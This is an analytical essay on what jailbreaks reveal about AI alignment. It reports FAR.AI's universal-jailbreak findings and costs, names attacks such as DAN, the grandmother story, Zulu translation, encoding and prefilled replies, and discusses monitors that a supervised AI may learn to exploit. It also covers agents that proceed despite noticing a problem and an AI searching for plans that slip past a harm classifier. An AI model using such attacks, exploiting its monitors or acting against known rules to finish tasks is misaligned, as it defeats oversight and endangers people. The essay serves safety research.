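Safeguards vary widely between developers. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models for FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and combined them at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced attacker put together another 500. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five subjects.

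In July 2026, testers found no universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the expert's attacks included 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Finding one by random search cost an average of about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini.

A more detailed estimate counts each near-duplicate attack as less than one new find and assumes that the attacker runs a quick check on each candidate before testing it in full.

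| Subject | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyberattacks | $206 | $581 |

The figures depend heavily on the method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts the cost for Grok and cyberattacks at $24, not the $206 given here. All the figures assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

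The most revealing differences are between topics within a single model. Gemini was easy to jailbreak on explosives, but nobody found a universal jailbreak for it on biology. When Timm and colleagues sent the requests without a jailbreak, Google's system blocked at least 97% of the biology requests before the model could answer, and none of the explosives requests. Grok showed a similar contrast. The extra protection for biology therefore seems to come largely from a separate filter rather than from a difference in what the chat model understands.

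Timm and colleagues also asked each model to label the plain requests as harmful or harmless. The models labelled every request harmful, except that Grok called one request about explosives harmless. The team counted a blocked question as a "harmful" label, and Claude Fable 5's safeguards blocked all the plain requests, so its labels don't show the model's own judgement. The systems around Gemini and Grok had blocked none of the explosives requests, so those labels probably came from the models. Both models could recognise the harm in a plain request and could still easily be made to help. This is evidence against a wrong concept of harm, at least for plainly worded requests. The previous section's experiments suggest that whether the models still recognised the harm inside a jailbreak depends on the attack.

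Judging a chat model by the behaviour of the whole system can be misleading, as a test of a newer model shows. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version of the model refused 2.1% of requests for help in evading safety checks on synthetic DNA orders when OpenAI's separate biological classifiers were off. With the full safeguards on, the system refused all of them. In some cases the unprotected model replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one before helping, which suggests that it had detected the danger. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even with the classifiers off.

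More recent models still differ. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For GPT-6.2 Astra it was 1.4% on chemical weapons and 2.9% on biological ones, and for Google's Gemini 4 Neon it was 5.7% and 6.2%. If attempts were independent, an attacker seeking help with chemical weapons would have an even chance of succeeding within about 50 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second. These rates cannot be compared directly with FAR.AI's costs, because the tracker counts single breaks, which are much easier to achieve than universal jailbreaks.

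### Why a higher price fits both explanations

Some newer models are much harder to jailbreak than earlier ones. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares two models released six months apart. Experts took 40 times as long to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in the later model as in the earlier one. Even so, AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

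It is tempting to read a higher price as a sign that the classifier's concept of harm has improved. FAR.AI's estimate is roughly a product of three numbers:

cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried before one works × attempts needed to test each candidate

None of these depends on why an attack works. Suppose one attack in 100 gets past a filter, and the developer adds a second filter that independently misses one in 100. Only one in 10,000 then gets past both, so the attacker has to try 100 times as many candidates, even though neither filter's concept of harm has changed.

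Correcting a wrong concept could make attacks harder by the same amount. Retraining removes the errors that attackers find most easily, and the remaining errors are rarer. But rare errors can still come from a wrong concept, as the ellipsoid's errors did.

Differences in how hard models are to jailbreak are more informative than the overall difficulty. If attacks worked mainly because models misunderstood requests, more capable models should resist them better. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's testing, reports only a weak relation (R² = 0.097), with capability scores accounting for about a tenth of the variation in resistance. Davies also reports that jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours to find, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content, and attributes the improvement to engineering investment. This makes general misunderstanding a less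 likely explanation but does not settle the main question, because developers can invest in better examples of dangerous biology as well as in extra filters.

A fall in both missed attacks and false alarms is better evidence that a classifier's judgement has improved. A stricter threshold cannot reduce false alarms, and neither can an extra filter that blocks conversations on its own. The exchange classifier reduced both kinds of error, but the gain may have come from the added context rather than a better concept of harm.

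### A short list and a limited search

Anthropic's classifiers learn a much easier concept than harm in general. The constitution can list the forbidden subjects, and for many of them experts already know which materials and steps are dangerous. Tests of safeguards tend to focus on the same kinds of subjects. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out subjects where the right response is a matter of judgement, such as bias and manipulation, and subjects that depend heavily on context, such as privacy.

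Even weapons experts do not always agree. Timm and colleagues had two specialists rate each of 180 technical requests, and the ratings were mixed for chemistry and explosives, where a dangerous procedure may also have an industrial use. "Catastrophe" is much harder to define with a list, because people could cause one in ways nobody has thought to include. A classifier could learn every category in Anthropic's constitution perfectly without learning what makes those categories bad.

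The testers' access and incentives also limited the search for failures. Anthropic's participants could not compute gradients through the classifier, as attackers of image networks can. They were paid for getting the model to answer a fixed set of questions, so they had little reason to look for strange errors elsewhere. The outside experts who broke the cascade had automated tools, and their success suggests that some of the apparent robustness came from the limits of the search.

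FAR.AI's automated search left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which can be especially effective against well-defended models. Even where it found no working attacks, many could still exist. If 1,000 randomly chosen attacks all fail, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 attacks of that kind would work. FAR.AI's building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so as many as 300,000 of them could work.

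## What the failures imply for an AI meant to avoid catastrophe

A weapons classifier fails when someone goes looking for its mistakes. An AI that plans its own actions might run into mistakes in its concept of catastrophe without any attacker, just by searching through a very large number of plans. In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed about whether training could produce a concept good enough to withstand such a search.

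### How exact does the boundary have to be?

Yudkowsky accepted that gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps, could produce humanlike abilities. But he expected the result to contain "weird squiggles", inputs that look typical of the training data but get a label its developers never intended. He thought a powerful intelligence would still be able to find such inputs even if developers had far more computing power by the time they tried to build human-level AI. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* also quotes him on the danger of relying on a better training method. A method able to reproduce a detailed human boundary from labelled examples might be so capable that developers could no longer assume it was neutral.

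Christiano thought adversarial training could probably remove the squiggles, though this would take a larger network and more data than a model needs to classify most altered pictures correctly. He wanted developers to train the model on the strange inputs the system produces, so that the training data would include new ones as the search found them.

He also doubted that safety requires an exact copy of the human boundary. He defined a catastrophe as a failure from which nobody could recover, even if it happened in a laboratory, and he hoped to train models that stay well away from one. For example, such a model might refuse to touch its own monitoring software instead of working out which changes are harmless. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* follows Christiano in calling this lower standard acceptability. Developers can be satisfied with a model that always behaves acceptably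 and earns a high reward on average.

Christiano gave a chance of more than one in three that alignment has solutions that keep working as AI systems grow, though he was not predicting success. He believed Yudkowsky gave it less than one in ten.

Another participant objected to the idea of a safety margin. They argued that an AI with a very large task, such as helping to prevent a nuclear war, has to weigh dangers in all its reasoning, so developers cannot treat catastrophe as a separate region for it to avoid. This seems right for ambitious tasks but not for modest ones. An AI that writes accounting software can stay far away from power stations and still do its job well, but one that defends power stations against hackers has to work with them.

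### Right on ordinary inputs, wrong under search

Zack Davis, who wrote *Ironing Out the Squiggles* in 2024, leaned cautiously towards Christiano because of the experiment with altered animal pictures. Davis also thinks it has become less likely that, as people once feared, a programmer would leave a single thing such as boredom out of an AI's values and get a universe filled with endless repetitions of one good experience. Image generators that learn from photographs, for example, do not leave out the nostrils when they produce faces.

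The image results from 2026 make the hope look less secure. Reznik and colleagues found that hardened networks still disagree with people about many pictures, and Salvatore and colleagues warn that it may be even harder to get an AI to behave as people intend across all possible images and texts.

Davis still worries that a function that judges whether an action looks good might be right on almost every natural input, yet be unsafe if an AI uses it to guide an enormous search for unnatural ones.

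Suppose a hospital asks an AI to shorten its waiting list. One plan in 100 is harmful, such as quietly removing patients who miss a phone call, and the harmful plans shorten the list more than the honest ones. A harm classifier checks every plan and misses one harmful plan in 1,000, so one plan in 100,000 is both harmful and approved. If the AI considers n plans, the chance that at least one of them is harmful and approved is

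1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ

The chance that the classifier approves at least one harmful plan is about 0.1% with 100 plans and above 99.99% with a million, when it approves about ten harmful plans on average. Because the AI chooses the approved plan that shortens the list most, it will almost certainly choose a harmful one from the million. The classifier is equally accurate in both cases, and nobody has tried to fool it.

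A search guided by the classifier's score can find errors much faster than random sampling. Random points almost never exposed the ellipsoid's mistakes, but someone who knew its shape could find one immediately.

### Must an AI search for its own loopholes?

Perhaps a well-designed AI would not choose plans this way. In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, Turner and Baker (2022) imagine two children. One cares only about doing what his mother would rate as hard work and good behaviour. As he gets cleverer, he discovers flaws in her judgement, and eventually finds that some strange scribbles on a blackboard would earn him a far higher rating than any homework. The other cares about working hard. He has no reason to look for the scribbles, because they would not get any work done.

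In a follow-up essay, Turner argues that an AI's values do not have to give the right answer on every possible input, because they guide the search for plans and the AI has no motive to look for inputs on which they fail. Turner gives the example of a kind man who becomes abusive whenever he enters a particular holiday house. If he knows this, he will avoid the house.

An AI that sincerely wants to avoid harm has a good reason not to trick itself deliberately, but that desire protects it less against honest mistakes. If its concept of harm is wrong, some harmful plans will look fine to it.

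Turner would expect a sensible AI to consider a few promising ideas, as a hospital manager would, instead of ranking a million. That would reduce the danger, but people want powerful AI partly for problems on which the familiar ideas have already failed. The argument also doesn't apply to a separate classifier that checks another AI's plans, because the planning AI may not care about harm and may have reason to look for the classifier's mistakes.

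### Do jailbreaks show that models never adopted the rule?

These arguments are about future systems. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, an essay on the AI risk and reasoning forum LessWrong, instead draws its evidence from present-day chat models. It argues against the view that capable models will acquire human values fairly easily because human writing is full of them.

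The essay covers only flagrant requests, such as a request for a nerve agent recipe. A model trained on much of the internet should have learned that people disapprove of helping with these. No labeller marked such a recipe as a good answer, so the training signal was correct for these requests. AI companies also have strong financial and legal reasons to stop jailbreaks.

The essay argues that if alignment by default were true, a rule against helping people cause obvious, serious harm should be one of the easiest for a model to adopt. The rule is simple, common in the training data and heavily reinforced in later training. Yet models have broken the rule when a user translated the request into Zulu, encoded it, put it in the past tense or placed it inside a data file. The essay concludes that models probably understood the rule but learned narrower habits that happened to produce the right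 refusals in training. It calls this inner misalignment, meaning that what a model pursues differs from what its training was supposed to instil.

According to a footnote, this is not merely a failure of adversarial robustness, because the models seem to know the rule and break it anyway.

The essay's claim that new models are jailbroken within days is out of date for some systems, since FAR.AI's testers found no universal jailbreak for two of the four they tried in July 2026. But separate filters may explain much of this result, and a filter's success is little evidence of which rules the chat model has adopted. The essay also allows for such progress, arguing that stopping jailbreaks after years of trial and error would not show that alignment is easy.

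### The replies, and attacks that change no facts

One reply is that the model has sound values but is easy to deceive. In a well-known jailbreak, the user says that their late grandmother used to sing the recipe for napalm as a lullaby. If the story were true, the user would already know the recipe, so repeating it would do no further harm and might comfort them. The model's mistake is believing an absurd story, and its decision is reasonable given that belief.

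Another reply is that the helpful, harmless assistant is still aligned, but the jailbreak made the model answer as a different character. A language model can imitate many characters, and a jailbreak such as "DAN", short for "Do Anything Now", prompts it to play one without rules.

The essay's list of attacks is a good test of both replies because many of the attacks give the model no false information about the world.

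| Attack | Does it make a false claim about the situation? | Does it introduce another character? |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmother's lullaby | Yes | No |
| "DAN" | No | Yes |
| Hundreds of invented examples of compliance | No | Arguably, by gradual drift |
| Past tense | Arguably, by suggesting historical interest | No |
| Translation into Zulu | No | No |
| Encoding, or a data file | No | No |

Deception cannot explain the last two rows, and it does not fully explain persuasion attacks. If a story had deceived the model into classifying a request as harmless, the model's internal harm signal should have dropped. But Zhao and colleagues found that in most of the persuasion attacks that worked on Qwen2, the model still internally represented the request as harmful. The model might have treated the harm as justified, as people sometimes do, but that would be a different mistake from classifying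 the request as harmless.

A defender of the character reply could say that Zulu also brings out a different character, but would need independent evidence, such as an internal measurement showing that the usual assistant had faded. Otherwise any failure could count as a change of character. In an interview that Qureshi summarises, the AI researcher Owain Evans guesses that most sophisticated agency in models works through characters, or personas. Evans also found that retraining could make a misaligned model look almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests, but certain prompts often brought back the old behaviour. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that the persona theory doesn't fully explain even how current AI behaves.

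Andreoletti, defending the essay's argument, grants that alignment may belong to characters more than to the whole model, but replies that the safety of the whole model is what matters. For alignment to happen by default, it would have to be easy both to train a good character and to keep that character in charge when users push against it. Jailbreaks are strong evidence that the second is not easy. An AI with power over anything important could still do harm when the good character was not in charge.

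Translation and encoding attacks are also a problem for the essay. Although they are the clearest cases in which nobody deceived the model or changed its character, they are also the cases in which it is least certain that the model recognised the harm. Models separate harmful from harmless requests poorly in some languages, and requests disguised as code left almost no harm signal in two small models. A correct, detailed answer to a dangerous chemistry question shows that the model understood the chemistry, but not that it recognised the danger.

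The essay's list leaves out an attack that supports its case better, where the attacker supplies the first words of the model's answer. The request is in plain language and contains no lies, and the harm signal is high. The model detects the harm and still answers, even if the supplied words introduce a more compliant speaker.

### Imperfect, or misaligned?

The mildest reply to the essay is that jailbreaks show that alignment is imperfect, not absent. How much this reply helps depends on the standard for alignment. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) ask how far a model stays aligned when a user constructs the worst inputs they can. Every system AISI has tested falls short of that standard.

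One reader of the jailbreak essay went further and cited a mathematical proof that a suitable prompt can make any possible behaviour almost certain, but withdrew the claim after rereading the proof. Another reader pointed out that defence can still work when a dangerous input exists, because the input may be too hard to find. Every encrypted file has a key that opens it, but the file is secure because finding the key takes too much computation.

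This is a good defence of chat models, since a chat model does not normally try to jailbreak itself and a person has to do the searching. It is weaker for an AI that pursues a long-term goal. If the best way to reach the goal breaks one of the AI's rules, the AI benefits from finding a way around the rule, and a more capable AI can search for longer.

### Having the concept, applying it and being moved by it

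Suppose a woman speeds through a village. She may have the wrong concept of a speed limit, believing that it applies only in daylight. She may understand speed limits but fail to apply this one because a hedge hides the sign. Or she may see the sign, know she is breaking the limit, and carry on because she is late.

The first two mistakes make her judgement wrong, but only the first is a fault in her concept. Ziegler argues that causing a catastrophe skilfully requires understanding. This gives some hope about missed signs, but none about a driver in a hurry.

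A bystander could not tell a driver who is speeding because he is in a hurry from one whose brakes have failed. Both know the speed limit and exceed it. The implementation reading covers both, because the judgement is right and the action is wrong, but only the hurried driver lacks sufficient motivation to obey.

The essay's footnote leaves a gap. When a model breaks a rule it knows, that is evidence against a wrong concept, but it is equally consistent with a lack of motivation to follow the rule and with a failure of whatever should have stopped the model. To show misalignment in the stronger sense, the essay would need evidence that something else motivated the model.

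The circumstances in which a model breaks a rule can help show whether the cause is a faulty safeguard or a competing motive. A faulty safeguard would fail whether or not breaking the rule helped the model finish a task or earn a reward. If the model breaks the rule mainly when doing so helps, a competing motive is the better explanation.

When an attacker supplies the opening of a reply, the model seems to be failing to stop rather than choosing to go on, since a model without any safety training had the same tendency to continue a text as it began. The web agents in *SEAM* that noted a problem and went ahead anyway seem to have put finishing the task first, although many of the other failures in that study were probably failures to notice the problem.

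Jailbreaks are good evidence that a model's knowledge of human values doesn't automatically govern what it does. They are weaker evidence that the model is pursuing a rival goal. Either fault could lead an AI to fail at avoiding catastrophe, but developers would need to fix them differently.

### What each explanation recommends

If the concept is wrong, developers need better data that covers more unusual cases. They can use matched pairs of examples that differ only in harm, and have people label the strange inputs that a search turns up. Research on images is a discouraging precedent. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini, quoted in Willison (2024), says that image researchers had a very simple objective and could easily find failures, but wrote thousands of papers and still struggled to find defences that worked.

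A reader of Davis's essay explains why plans would be harder to classify reliably than pictures. Adversarial training assumes that the attacker can make only limited changes, which leave the correct label the same. A superintelligent AI that is rearranging the world has no such limit, and even a small change to a plan can turn a good outcome into a terrible one. Asking people to label every plan would be slow, and they might have blind spots that a search could find.

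If the concept of harm is right but fails to control behaviour, developers should strengthen the link from judgement to action, as *HARC* did, though this helps little when an attack leaves the system with almost no judgement to act on. If the concept is wrong, a stronger link will make the system act on its mistakes more reliably. For example, if a probe flags nearly every question about malware, the system would then block questions from people who clean up after malware attacks.

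If an AI has a motive that competes with avoiding catastrophe, fixing the problem requires changing what the AI wants, as Turner proposes. A filter can stop some of its plans, but the AI will still have a reason to look for others that get through.

Redundant monitors are attractive because developers can add them without knowing which explanation is right. How much they help depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose each monitor misses one harmful plan in 1,000. If their errors are independent, two monitors together miss one in a million. But suppose a tenth of each monitor's misses come from a flaw in the rules that all the monitors learned from. Then they all miss the same one plan in 10,000, and even ten monitors together would miss at least that many. Redundancy therefore protects against faults peculiar to one monitor much better than it protects against a wrong concept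 of harm that all of them share.

The AI under supervision may also learn to exploit its monitors. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from FAR.AI, estimates this risk for several ways of training or checking a main AI with another learned system. It rates the risk as high when the main AI is rewarded for scoring well with a learned judge, because this gives it a strong incentive to find the judge's errors. It rates the risk as low to medium when the main AI learns by imitating examples, because that incentive is weak.

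### When the search is strong enough

The choice of remedy matters most when the search is limited. Let a be the chance that an AI misjudges a harmful plan as harmless, and b the chance that it judges the plan correctly but carries it out anyway. The chance that the plan goes ahead is

a + (1 − a)b

If a and b are both one in a million, about two harmful plans in a million go ahead. Perfecting either the concept (a = 0) or the link (b = 0) lowers the rate to one in a million. But if the AI searches through ten million harmful plans, either repair only reduces the expected number of failures from about 20 to 10, and one failure is enough for a catastrophe when the harmful plans are also the most effective ones.

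Both explanations therefore predict disaster under a strong enough search, unless training removes all the relevant errors. With his wide margin, Christiano aims to remove only the errors about catastrophes, which is easier than removing every error. The other option is to use a weaker search.

Always taking the best plan made it almost certain that the hospital's AI would choose a harmful one. The AI could instead choose at random from the best 1% of plans, an approach researchers call quantilizing. If it considered a million plans and ten of them were harmful but approved, it would be choosing from 10,000 plans, and its chance of picking a harmful one would be at most 0.1%.

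Turner and Baker object that the result depends on where the plans come from. The best 1% of all the action sequences an AI could take might contain hardly any good plans. The hospital could instead draw from plans like those human managers propose, but then it would be unlikely to get the unusual solutions it wanted a powerful AI to find.
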